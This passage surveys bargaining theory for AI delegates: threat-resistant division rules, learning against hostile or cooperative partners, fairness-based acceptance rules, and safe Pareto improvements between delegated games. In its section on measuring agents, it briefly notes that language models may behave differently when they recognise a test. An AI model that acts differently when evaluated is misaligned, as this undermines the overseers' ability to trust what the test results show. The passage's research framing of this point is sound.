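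In the hot-dog example, if the first vendor chooses first, it parks at the beach. The second could earn $100 by joining it but only $80 at the airport, so the first pays it $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If the second vendor chooses first, it also parks at the beach. The first could earn $300 by joining it but only $240 at the airport, so the second offers it $60 to go there, which would leave the second with $140. The first does better by swapping places and guaranteeing the second $140, which leaves the first with $540. Averaged over the two orders, the first vendor gets $560 and the second $120.

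The CoCo value was $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second. In that calculation, both vendors threatened only what they would have done anyway, so there was no extortion to remove, yet the ROSE value halves the second vendor's payoff.

Diffractor claims that the ROSE value's payoffs add up to the largest possible total, that small changes in the payoff table cause only small changes in the value, and that every party gets at least its security level. Diffractor also claims that a free action that only destroys some of another party's payoff, whatever else happens, has no effect. Such an action lowers the total and the target's best response by the same amount, so the threatener can't extract any more than before.

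Most threats are conditional, however, like the lawsuit that follows only if the talks fail. Diffractor concedes that these still pay, though in proportion to what the threatener can get out of them and not to how much they hurt. The lawsuit example can test this. Suppose each side demands a share of the 10, and the fallbacks apply if the demands add up to more than 10. The first party can choose whether to carry out its threat, and the second has no threat. The formulas then give these splits:

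| First party's threat | Payoffs if carried out | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Costs it 2, the other 1 | 0, 1 | 5, 5 | 5.5, 4.5 |
| Costs it 1, the other 2 | 1, 0 | 5.5, 4.5 | 6, 4 |
| Costs it 1, the other 10 | 1, −8 | 9.5, 0.5 | 6, 4 |

The ROSE value limits what the first party can gain from the worst threat, but it gives that party more than the CoCo value does for the two milder threats, including one that would hurt the first party more than the second. When the first party moves first, it can claim everything above what the threat would leave the second party, regardless of how much carrying out the threat would hurt the first party itself. When the second party moves first, the first can still get 2.

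If payoffs aren't transferable, a bargaining problem can also have several ROSE solutions, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Diffractor suggests that they bargain over the solutions themselves, with the worst solution for each side as the new fallback, and repeat this until little disagreement remains. He expects the process to converge quickly but has not proved it. Each ROSE solution is at least as good for both sides as flipping a coin and letting the winner choose any deal the loser would still accept.

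### Threateners who are already committed

A rule for dividing gains protects a party only if its counterparty follows it. Suppose the second principal tells its delegate to ignore threats and insist on 5. If the first delegate has really bound itself to sue, the talks fail and the second principal gets 0 instead of 4.5. Refusing only with some probability would reduce the expected loss. The instruction to refuse can prevent the threat if the first side foresees it and decides that committing is pointless, but not if the first side commits without checking or guesses wrong.

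In the comments on Diffractor's first proposal, a reader defends the CoCo value on similar grounds. Parties can choose a whole policy in advance, and a driver in chicken may do best with a policy of going straight if bargaining breaks down, which makes the threat a real part of the driver's plan. But two drivers who both reason this way will crash if each treats the other's refusal to swerve as a threat to ignore.

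The same reader points out that equilibrium fallbacks give parties a reason to change their preferences before the talks begin. A principal can change a software delegate's preferences by rewriting its mandate. If the mandate makes the delegate count each unit of damage to the other side as a gain of 1, then suing after talks fail is worth 3 to the delegate (the principal's payoff of 1 plus 2 for the damage), while letting the matter go is worth 2. Suing is now the delegate's best response, so it counts as an equilibrium fallback, and the split returns to 5.5 and 4.5.

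Another suggestion in the comments is to base the disagreement point on what actually happens when bargaining fails. This is hard to observe, because when the parties reach an agreement, no one sees what would have happened without it. Software delegates might make it easier, because a principal could run copies of its own delegate through failed talks and see whether they carry out their threats when doing so can no longer gain them anything.

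## Opponents who are not trying to do harm

The security level in the capacity example is 0 only because the partner might Block, and a partner has no reason to Block unless it wants to do harm. Most counterparties have other aims, and a delegate that prepares only for harmful ones can miss most of a deal's value.

A *hostile* partner wants to lower the delegate's payoff and will give up some of its own payoff to do so. A *self-interested* partner wants the highest payoff for itself and is indifferent to the delegate's. It Cheats in a single round, but if the two firms deal with each other every day, it may Honour if this leads the delegate to Honour too. A *cooperative* partner wants both firms to do well and Honours unless the other side takes advantage of it. At the start, most partners are of *unknown type*, and their first moves may not reveal which type they are, because a self-interested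 partner may Honour and a cooperative one may Cheat to protect itself.

Suppose the firms renew their agreement every day for 100 days. The partner opens with Honour and then copies the delegate's previous move. A cautious delegate Cheats every day, because Cheat never yields less than Honour against any single move. It gets 5 on the first day and 1 on each of the other 99, for a total of 104. A delegate that always Honours gets 300.

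The cautious delegate gains no protection from hostility in return. A partner who Blocks every day holds both delegates to 0. Playing Cheat protects only against a partner who Cheats, and a delegate could get nearly all of that protection by Honouring until the partner first Cheats and then Cheating for good. Against a partner who always Cheats, it would lose 1 on the first day and nothing afterwards. Always playing safe is a mistake because it treats a self-interested partner as if it were hostile. A self-interested partner's behaviour often depends on how well it is treated, which isn't true of a hostile partner.

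### Learning what a partner is like

A delegate that deals with the same partner many times can adjust to what it observes. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out three requirements for a program that learns while it plays. The user picks a small margin ε and a small failure probability δ. After enough rounds, the program's average payoff must meet these conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

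- *Targeted optimality*: against any opponent in a chosen target class, it comes within ε of the best possible response to that opponent.
- *Compatibility*: against a copy of itself, it comes within ε of a benchmark. To find the benchmark, discard every Nash equilibrium that another one improves on for some party at no cost to the other, and take the program's lowest payoff in those that remain.
- *Safety*: against anybody at all, it falls no more than ε below the security level.

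Their algorithm starts by bullying, which means committing to the strategy that would give it the highest payoff if the opponent responded in its own interest. If the opponent's moves look like random draws from one fixed distribution, the algorithm switches to the best response to that distribution. If they don't, it keeps bullying if that has produced good payoffs, and otherwise responds to the opponent's recent moves. Whenever its average payoff drops too far below the security level, it plays its maximin strategy for a while.

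Powers and Shoham state that this algorithm meets all three requirements when the target class is *stationary* opponents, who draw every move from the same distribution regardless of what has happened before. The result covers any two-player game with known payoffs, not just zero-sum games, but they omit the proof for length. The number of rounds needed grows with 1/ε³, so halving the margin ε takes eight times as many rounds. They also ran a tournament of 200,000-round games. Against every opponent except itself, their program did better than the other programs they tested. The pure bully did better against their program than the program did against itself, because the program always gives in to a bully.

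In the capacity example, though, a delegate could meet all three requirements and never earn 3. The best response to a stationary partner is to Cheat. Cheat/Cheat is the only equilibrium of a single round, so the delegate's benchmark against a copy of itself is 1. The safety requirement guarantees only 0. The first requirement doesn't apply to a partner who copies the delegate's last move, because that partner isn't stationary.

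Some older standards for learning do worse still, because they rule cooperation out. A *universally consistent* learner must do at least as well as the best fixed move would have done against the opponent's actual record. Suppose the delegate and the copying partner have both Honoured for 100 days. Against the partner's record, Cheat would have earned 500 instead of 300, so the learner counts its cooperation as a loss of 200, even though the partner Honoured only because the delegate did. As Powers and Shoham point out, the only universally consistent strategy against such a partner in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect every time.

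The remedy is to target a larger class of opponents. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) describes a later algorithm, TPCM(A), that tests whether an opponent is willing to cooperate, can be trained to cooperate, or simply reacts to the last few rounds. TPCM(A) does as well as possible against the opponents it targets, reaches efficient outcomes with copies of itself and still guarantees its security level. A delegate like this could get 3 from the copying partner.

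### Risking only what has been won

Even a short trial of cooperation can take a delegate below its floor. In the version of the capacity example where Honouring a partner who Cheats yields −2, Cheat still secures 0 but Honour does not.

The delegate can pay for the trial out of earlier gains. It Cheats for four days. If the partner also Cheats, the delegate earns 1 a day and finishes the fourth day 4 above its security level. It then Honours on the fifth and sixth days and can lose at most 4. If the partner copies the delegate's last move, the partner Cheats on the fifth day and Honours on the sixth, and from then on both firms can earn 3 a day. If the partner Cheats regardless, the delegate's total is back to 0 after six days, and it returns to Cheating. If the partner Blocks from the start, the delegate has no gains to spend and never runs the trial. In all of these cases, its total never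 falls below 0.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines *safe exploitation*, a term from game theory, as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while keeping at least the value of the game in expectation. The best-known algorithms come from Ganzfried and Sandholm. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking that value, but later found ways to do it. One of these, RWYWE ("risk what you've won in expectation"), plays an equilibrium strategy by default. When an opponent's mistake gives the player more than the value of the game, the player can risk the excess on a strategy aimed at the opponent's apparent weakness.

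The words "in expectation" are needed because a player can't safely risk winnings that came from luck. In matching pennies, suppose the first player flips a fair coin in round one and, only if it wins, plays a predictable move in round two. A hostile opponent beats the predictable move, so the player ends with 0 (1 − 1) if it won round one. If it lost, it flips again and ends with −1 on average. Its overall average is −½, below the 0 it could have secured. A fair coin earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does, so no mistake by the opponent can raise the expected winnings of a player who flips one. Ganzfried and Sandholm call strategies that do make such mistakes "gifts", and safe exploitation is impossible without them.

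The proofs are for two-player zero-sum games. The accounting carries over to other games because it uses only the player's own payoffs and security level, but the default strategy does not carry over. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees the value of the game. In the data-centre example, always going to site A is part of an equilibrium but guarantees nothing. A delegate in a mixed-motive game should therefore fall back on its security strategy. It should also be careful about what it exploits. A partner who Honours every day is offering a gift in this sense, but a delegate that takes it by Cheating may lead the partner to Cheat too.

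*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) considers a looser requirement. The player's total loss compared with a chosen safe strategy must stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasts, and the player must also learn to do nearly as well as the best single move. A player can do both if it sees what every move would have earned. An earlier result showed that a player who sees only its own payoffs cannot do both when the safe strategy is a single fixed move, such as always Cheating, but *Best of Both Worlds* shows that it can with some other safe strategies.

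Damer and Gini found another problem with only limiting how far the worst case may fall. An opponent may have a punishing move that hurts the player equally whatever the player does. In the original table, Block gives the delegate 0 whether it Honours or Cheats, so both options have the same worst case and the limit rules out neither. The delegate then plays the best reply to its prediction of the partner, even if a self-interested partner is exploiting that prediction.

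Their own method deals with the two dangers separately. It assumes that the partner behaves as predicted with probability w and otherwise responds in its own interest, and it keeps the worst-case average no more than r below the security level. In the data-centre example, the first principal gets 2 at site A and 1 at site B, its security level is 2/3, and its partner prefers B. Suppose the delegate predicts that the partner will go to B. With r = 0, the delegate must play its security strategy, which is to go to B two times in three. With r = 0.2, it can go to B about 77% of the time, which raises its average against a partner at B from 0.67 to 0.77 but lowers its worst-case average to 0.47. Once r reaches 2/3, it can choose either site with certainty. It then goes to B if w is above ½, and otherwise goes to A and relies on a self-interested partner to follow.

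### Partners who adapt too

In the trial of cooperation, the delegate Cheats for the first four days. This does no lasting harm if its partner copies the last move, but if its partner never forgives a first Cheat, the delegate permanently loses the payoff of 3 a day. A delegate that doesn't know its partner can't rule out every such mistake, because another partner might be just as unforgiving about the opposite move.

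*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that a player can fail to learn to cooperate even when its partner always forgives. Two players, Alice and Bob, repeat a game forever. Alice knows her payoffs but not Bob's strategy. She compares her long-run average payoff with what the best strategy on a short list of fixed strategies would have earned against Bob. Bob is forgiving in the sense that the history of play doesn't affect the long-run average Alice would earn by committing to any given strategy on the list from then on.

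The proof uses a game in which Alice and Bob each choose one of N sites, and Alice gets 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that Alice's learning program always eventually settles on a site. Bob picks sites at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he meets her only at the site she was least likely to settle on, and keeps choosing at random whenever she goes anywhere else. She can expect little more than 2/N, although she would have earned 1 by committing to the right site.

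Now suppose her program never stops trying new sites. Bob works out how long she is likely to stay at each one and picks at random until just after she would normally leave. He would have joined her at any site if she had waited, but she hardly ever waits long enough and gets about 1/N. A program that sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't is open to a combination of the two strategies. Whatever program Alice uses, there is a forgiving Bob against whom her average falls short by at least

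½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. With ten sites this is about 0.32, and it approaches ½ as the number of sites grows.

This Bob is an odd partner. He knows Alice's program in full, and the argument doesn't consider his own payoffs, so nothing explains why he would act this way. When Alice's program may or may not settle, his strategy may also be impossible for any computer to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a program could succeed against every forgiving partner that a computer can run.

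A milder version of the problem also arises with ordinary partners. Suppose a partner goes to whichever site the delegate has visited most often. After 100 days at site A, the delegate has to spend 101 days at site B before the partner follows, so a 50-day trial of B does not show what the payoff would be once the partner was there too. Guarantees for learning programs usually depend on a trial of some fixed length being long enough, which is not true when the partner remembers every visit. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that the partner adapts for a reason, such as expecting to gain more than it would from a simpler strategy, but they leave the algorithms to future work.

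Alice can still secure her floor of 1/N by choosing sites at random, but she can't guarantee a payoff close to 1 with every partner who would have allowed it.

### Partners with a different idea of fairness

Two delegates may both want a deal and still disagree about what is fair. Suppose they have 10 to divide, and one, the claimant, makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the other, the responder, refuses, both get nothing. The responder thinks 5 each is fair, but the claimant demands 6.

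In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky suggests that a responder sometimes accept an excessive demand, with a probability just low enough that the claimant expects less from it than from a fair one. If the responder considers 5 fair, the probability of accepting a demand for 6 should be slightly less than 5/6, because 5/6 of 6 is 5, which the claimant could have had for certain. He rejects two simpler policies, because accepting anything invites claimants to demand more, and refusing every demand above 5 leaves the responder with nothing when a claimant honestly puts the fair share at 5.01.

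Yudkowsky's example of such a rule is to accept a demand of c, when c is more than 5, with probability

p = (5/c)^1.01.

The exponent of 1.01 makes each further increase in the demand slightly worse for the claimant.

| Claimant demands | Chance of acceptance | Claimant's average | Responder's average | Average lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 1.68 |
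| 8 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 | 3.78 |
| 9 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 4.48 |

Compared with an even split, a demand of 6 lowers the claimant's average payoff by only 0.01 and the responder's by 1.67. The responder would get 4 by always accepting, so the policy loses it an average of 0.67 each time someone makes this demand. It can make up that loss only if the policy deters claimants from making the demand. The claimant therefore has to know or guess the policy beforehand, since a responder who already faces the demand would do better to take the 4. Yudkowsky assumes that each side can predict how the other decides, and he concedes that nobody has derived such a rule from first principles.

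The rule's margin is also very small. If one responder in 100 accepts everything, a claimant who can't tell responders apart averages slightly more than 5 by demanding 6. Even if one responder in ten accepts everything, the others can remove this advantage by lowering their acceptance rate for a demand of 6 from 83% to 81%. Human players are much harsher. In $10 experiments that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 79% of offers of $4 and 45% of offers of $3, so a proposer who tried to keep $7 averaged only $3.15.

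A claimant that can take the same demand to other responders is harder to deter. If it can keep asking until one accepts, it still gets 6, minus what it loses from the delay. Yudkowsky's forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which discusses a related principle, therefore requires negotiators to consider the other side's alternatives.

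Now suppose both sides are sincere. The first firm believes that 6 for itself and 4 for the second is fair, because it supplies more of the machines. The second believes that 5 each is fair. If the first makes the demand, the second accepts with probability 5/6, and the firms average 5 and 3.33 respectively. If the second demands 5, which the first considers 1 too many, the first accepts with probability 4/5, and they average 4 each. If a coin toss decides who makes the demand, they average 4.5 and 3.67, so together they lose an average of 1.83 of the 10 although neither is trying to exploit the other. If each sincerely believed it deserved 7, each would accept the other's demand with probability only 3/7, and on average they would lose more than half of the 10.

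The forum post describes a less wasteful way to disagree. A negotiator may accept a deal that is unfair to it, but only if the other side also gets less than the negotiator considers fair. The two firms could settle on 4.9 for the first and 3.9 for the second. Each then gets less than the other thinks it deserves (5 for the first and 4 for the second), so neither has gained from its own view of fairness. Both do better than they would with the coin and the random refusals.

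In the comments, Stuart Armstrong describes the limiting case, in which each side gets exactly what the other thinks it deserves. Here that is 5 and 4, which leaves 1 unused. Another commenter objects that a delegate then loses nothing by exaggerating its own fair share, so one that is slightly spiteful, or just careless, can cut the other side's payoff without reducing its own. If each side gets slightly less than Armstrong's amounts, such as 4.9 and 3.9, exaggerating also slightly lowers the delegate's own payoff. Either way some value is wasted, and the parties will be tempted to reopen the talks to divide it. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had proved earlier that some waste is unavoidable, because no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give parties no reason to lie about what they want.

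### Measuring what delegates are like

All these methods work better when a delegate knows something about its partner in advance. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that testing AI agents by counting how often they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma reveals little about how more advanced agents will behave in real dealings. Language models react strongly to how the experimenter words the situation, and the classic games probably appeared in their training data. They may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that isn't yet good at pursuing goals may cooperate only because it hasn't noticed that it could gain by defecting, so its cooperation would give false reassurance about its successors.

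Cecilia Elena Tilli, who wrote the proposal, suggests measuring narrower properties one at a time, in many tasks, and separately studying how each affects what happens when agents interact. Her list, from a 2025 workshop, has five groups: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, attitudes to norms, and strategic ability. Several of the properties would help sort partners into the types above. One is spite, a preference for others to do badly. In the capacity example, a delegate facing a partner who Cheats would prefer Block to Cheat only if it valued each unit of harm to the partner at more than two units of its own payoff, so a test could look for agents above that threshold. Another is what an agent assumes about a stranger, which determines whether it opens with Honour or Cheat. A third is how easily others can exploit it, and a delegate that always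 accepts 4 out of 10 would do badly on this measure.

Tilli doesn't claim that every property on the list is desirable. Being hard to exploit, for instance, protects an agent's principal, but the effect on everyone else depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use it. She also warns that many of today's models' tendencies come from training for helpfulness and harmlessness, so their scores may not carry over to agents trained for other purposes. The proposal sets out what to measure but reports no measurements. Tilli would keep full bargaining simulations to check whether agents with known properties produce the outcomes those properties predict.

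## Instructions that leave neither principal worse off than before

In the earlier data-centre example, two delegates must each pick a site, and each principal gets 2 at its favourite site and 1 at the other's. The principals can't predict what will happen. Choosing the site by coin toss would give each of them 1.5 on average. But if each principal expects its own favourite to win anyway, each expects 2 without the toss, and neither will agree to it.

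A principal in this position can still ask for a different kind of floor, namely whatever it would have received if the delegates had played as usual. Nobody needs to know how much that is. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define a *safe Pareto improvement* as a change to the delegates' instructions that is certain to give every principal at least this much. Write Π(G) for the outcome that the delegates would reach in the original game G, and Π(G′) for the outcome they would reach under the new instructions. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

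uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every principal i, with certainty.

The payoffs uᵢ are the principals' own, even if the new instructions tell the delegates to pursue something else.

When the principals can predict the original outcome, an ordinary binding agreement meets this definition. In a single round of the capacity example, both delegates Cheat and each principal gets 1, so an agreement to Honour, worth 3 to each, is a safe improvement. The idea is more useful when a game has several equilibria, because game theorists have no generally accepted way to predict which one the players will reach. A principal also often delegates a decision because it can't analyse the game.

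### Two countries and a desert

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each has a delegate decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

| | Armed demand | Armed restraint | Unarmed demand | Unarmed restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Armed demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Armed restraint** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
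| **Unarmed demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Unarmed restraint** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If two armed countries both make demands, they go to war. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each delegate does better with an army whatever the other does. That leaves the four cells in the upper left, where both countries are armed. These cells contain two equilibria in which one country demands and the other holds back, and a third in which each delegate demands with probability ¼. The delegates may not settle on the same equilibrium, in which case war is possible.

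The countries now instruct their delegates to choose only between the unarmed options and to treat two unarmed demands as worth −3 to each side, although each country would really get 1. To the delegates, the four cells in the lower right then have the same payoffs as the four in the upper left. If the delegates choose as they would have before, each old outcome turns into a new one as follows.

| Old outcome | Countries' payoffs | New outcome | Countries' payoffs |
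|---|---|---|---|
| Two armed demands | −3, −3 | Two unarmed demands | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands, both armed | 2, 0 | Only the first demands, both unarmed | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands, both armed | 0, 2 | Only the second demands, both unarmed | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands, both armed | 1, 1 | Neither demands, both unarmed | 1, 1 |

The method removes the war and changes nothing else. A country whose delegate would have given way still gets 0, so the result is no fairer.

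The delegates need the false payoff of −3 so that they still treat a clash as harmful and make the same choices as before, even though two unarmed demands do no harm. If they worked with the true payoff of 1, each would do better to demand, whatever the other did. Both would then always demand and each country would always get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have got 2.

Each country's new instructions must also depend on the other's. If one country disarmed unconditionally, the other could tell its delegate to arm and collect 5. So each country tells its delegate to follow the new instructions if the other delegate has matching ones, and otherwise to make an armed demand. Against an armed demand a country can get at most 0, and it never gets less than 0 under the new instructions, so neither country gains by giving its delegate different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer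 prove that conditional instructions like these can support any safe improvement as an equilibrium, provided the original game would have given each principal at least its punishment value. (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), build improvements from programs that renegotiate bad outcomes.)

### What the delegates have to be like

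An action is *strictly dominated* if some other action does better whatever the other side does. The argument needs two assumptions about how delegates play. The first is that they never choose strictly dominated actions, and that removing those actions from the table doesn't change how they play the rest. This is why the twelve cells with an unarmed country don't matter in the original desert game.

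Ruling out dominated actions is doubtful when delegates deal with each other repeatedly. In the capacity example it leaves only Cheat, yet delegates who meet every day may Honour for months, and might use Block to punish a partner who Cheats. A delegate that can commit itself in advance is another exception, like the one that bound itself to file a lawsuit it would later prefer to drop. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede both points. They assume that the delegates play once and can't make further commitments or appoint delegates of their own. Covering 100 days of sharing capacity would mean treating each complete plan for the 100 days as a single action, and Cheating every day does not dominate all the other plans.

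The second assumption is that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are *isomorphic*, if renaming the actions and rescaling each party's payoffs turns one game into the other. Rescaling replaces each payoff v with mv + b, where m is greater than 0. The parties can have different values of m and b, but each party's values must be the same in every cell of the payoff table.

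Names can affect what delegates choose, though. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, which he called a focal point. If two delegates both go to site A because it comes first in the alphabet, renaming the sites could lead them to choose differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the choice belongs in the description of the game. The assumption then either doesn't apply or applies only if somebody translates the context along with the actions.

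This reply leaves a practical problem for delegates built on language models, which are sensitive to wording. Suppose the second country's delegate would not have made an armed demand but makes an unarmed one because it sounds harmless. The payoffs then change from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, so the first country is worse off for having agreed. An experimenter could test for this by giving a model both versions of the game and comparing its choices.

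Rock-paper-scissors shows why the second assumption needs careful wording. Renaming rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock leaves the game's structure unchanged. If a delegate had to respect every such renaming, then whenever it played rock it would also have to play paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that the delegates' choices match under one of the possible renamings. They prove that if one renaming leaves no principal worse off, then every renaming does.

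To show that the two assumptions can hold together, they imagine that each delegate owns a book with one page for every possible game structure. The delegate removes the dominated actions, finds the page for the structure that remains and plays the move printed there. The printer made any random choices when producing the book. If a delegate instead randomised during play, it might get a different result in the new game than it would have got in the old one, and the guarantee would then cover only the principals' average payoffs.

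### Reasoning from one game to another

Both assumptions are claims about *outcome correspondence*. Such a claim links each outcome of one game to a set of possible outcomes of another. Let Φ(o) be the set linked to outcome o. Then

G ~Φ G′ means that Π(G′) is certain to be in Φ(Π(G)).

One can chain these claims together. In the desert example, the first assumption links the full table to its four upper-left cells, and the second links those cells to the four unarmed ones. The last step is to check that no link lowers any principal's payoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement depends on a correspondence that passes this check.

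*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the reasoning to anyone who can choose which game other people will play. Suppose an outsider could double every payoff in the four armed cells of the desert game and then add 4, so that −3, 0, 1 and 2 become −2, 4, 6 and 8. The structure stays the same and every outcome is better for both countries, so an outsider who wants both to do well should choose the new version without predicting who will demand what. The designer of a marketplace for delegates could compare two sets of trading rules in the same way.

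The 2025 paper treats correspondences as constraints and examines what follows from them. Besides chaining two claims, one can reverse a claim or combine two claims about the same pair of games. If one claim limits the new outcome to x or y and another limits it to y or z, the outcome must be y. If any assumptions are allowed, these rules miss some safe improvements. The general problem is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the rules find every safe improvement that follows from a broad class of natural assumptions, including the two above, and in those cases a computer can apply them efficiently.

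That settles whether one given game improves on another, but searching for new instructions can still be slow. The 2021 paper shows that deciding whether a game has an improvement like the one in the desert is NP-complete, because it requires fitting the cells that remain after the removals back into the original table so that each lands on a cell at least as good. The search is manageable when only a few actions survive the removals.

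### Promises that outsiders can check

A court could see whether a country had raised an army, but not easily whether the country's delegate had valued a clash at −3 or at 1. A country therefore has a reason to secretly give its delegate the true payoffs. A delegate that always demands earns its country 1.75 on average if the other delegate demands one time in four, compared with 1 if both delegates play the mixed equilibrium under the agreed instructions.

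Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that use only promises an observer can check after the fact by watching what the parties do. Courts could then enforce the promises, or a party that broke them could lose its reputation. The paper considers three kinds:

- In *disarmament*, the parties promise not to take certain actions.
- In a *token game*, the parties first make choices that have no effect in themselves, and promise to act in a specified way depending on the result.
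- In a *default-conditional commitment*, the parties reveal what they would have done and promise to act on that information.

In one example of a token game, a newly navigable seaway lies between two countries. Each country already owns part of it, and the rest is in dispute. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can do so with its navy or by announcement. Claiming the whole seaway is dominated, because it brings −10 if the other country claims only the disputed part. But if both claimed the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1, for a total of 7, which is more than they can reach together by claiming only the disputed part.

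In the token game, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and both turn their papers over together.

| Papers | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First "announcement", second "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.6v + 2, so the structure is the same and no payoff has fallen. (The paper prints −5.5 in the last row, but its own formula gives −4.) To produce the payoffs of 5 and 2, the countries promise to use a public lottery that selects the outcome worth 8 and −1 two times in three, and the reverse one time in three. If both countries expected to win the token game, no fixed division could have replaced it, because each would have demanded close to 5 and there are only 7 to share.

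If "navy" is written on both papers, the countries fight a real war half the time, which gives them a payoff of −4. The desert scheme removed war altogether, but only by giving the delegates false payoffs that nobody else could inspect. A token game has to keep some of the harm because the true payoffs must have the same structure as in the original game, but it works even if the principals play it themselves.

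Default-conditional commitments are more powerful. If all the parties can credibly show what they would have done, they can jointly replace any inefficient outcome with a better one. An improvement therefore exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after the removals. With software, a principal might show what its delegate would have done by letting the other side run a copy of it.

Other improvements require credible instructions from only one principal. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource and each chooses one of two projects. The first robot can steal from the resource, and the second can guard it, which slows both robots down. By default, the first steals and the second guards. If the first principal makes stealing impossible, the second robot has no reason to guard. The payoffs then rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5 when both robots choose the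 first project, and from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3 when both choose the second. When they choose different projects, the payoffs rise from 1 each to at least 2 each. The first principal must also tell its robot to value these outcomes at the old payoffs, so that its choice of project doesn't change.

The first principal could instead order its robot to work honestly on the second project. The other robot would do best to follow, and the first principal would be sure of a payoff of 5. In the journal version of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the second principal might retaliate, as people often do when somebody forces an unfair division on them. The second principal would have no such reason to resist a change that can't leave it worse off.

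### Paying to keep the structure

More games have safe improvements if the parties can also pay each other. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a version of chicken in which the first driver gets slightly more from winning than the second does.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Token game with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
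| Only the first dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

When the tokens show that only the second driver dares, the first driver dares instead and the second swerves. The first then pays the second 4, which leaves the first with 2 and the second with 5. The second driver neither gains nor loses from the scheme.

Safe improvements become impossible when too many outcomes already produce the largest possible total. In such an outcome, one party can gain only if another loses, so the payoffs must stay as they are. If two different payoffs of the same party must stay fixed, then m must be 1 and b must be 0 in mv + b, so that party's other payoffs can't change either. In a symmetric version of chicken, where a lone daring driver gets 5 and the other gets 1, every outcome except the crash has a total of 6, so the drivers have no safe improvement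 even with payments.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. The drivers promise never to crash. If both tokens are "dare", they swerve instead and each pays the outsider 12, which reduces their payoff from 3 to −9, the same as in a crash. The other outcomes keep their old payoffs. Before playing, the drivers sell the outsider the right to these payments. In the mixed equilibrium each driver dares with probability 1/6, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. At that price each driver gains 0.33 whatever happens, and their average total rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows.

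Only the outsider needs an opinion about how likely the crash is. The scheme fails if the outsider can influence how the drivers play, or if the drivers can make other commitments before the sale, since they could then raise the price by promising to play recklessly. The drivers should not learn the price until they have finished playing, because it reveals what the outsider expects.

In the paper, the parties can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff. This can preserve the structure when raising one party's payoff would otherwise raise the other's by the wrong amount. In two-party games where ordinary token games offer no improvement, such promises can help only one of the parties.

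### How often safe improvements exist

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-party games for each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they recorded whether a safe improvement existed and how much the best one raised the parties' total payoff, treating all outcomes left after the removals as equally likely. Safe improvements existed substantially more often for token games with payments or with destroyed payoffs than for ordinary token games or altered payoffs for delegates, and the gains were larger. Payments helped token games far more than they helped the other methods. Payoffs drawn from a normal distribution gave similar results.

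The answer also depends on which actions one is willing to remove. In a second test, they removed every action that does worse than some random mixture of other actions, not just those that do worse than a single alternative. Depending on the method, this raised the share of games with an improvement by between 11.3% and 53.4% in relative terms. (A rise from 10% of games to 15% would count as 50%.)

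These rates are for tables of random payoffs. The payoffs in a real price negotiation or sharing agreement follow a pattern, so a principal can't use the rates to estimate its own chance of finding an improvement.

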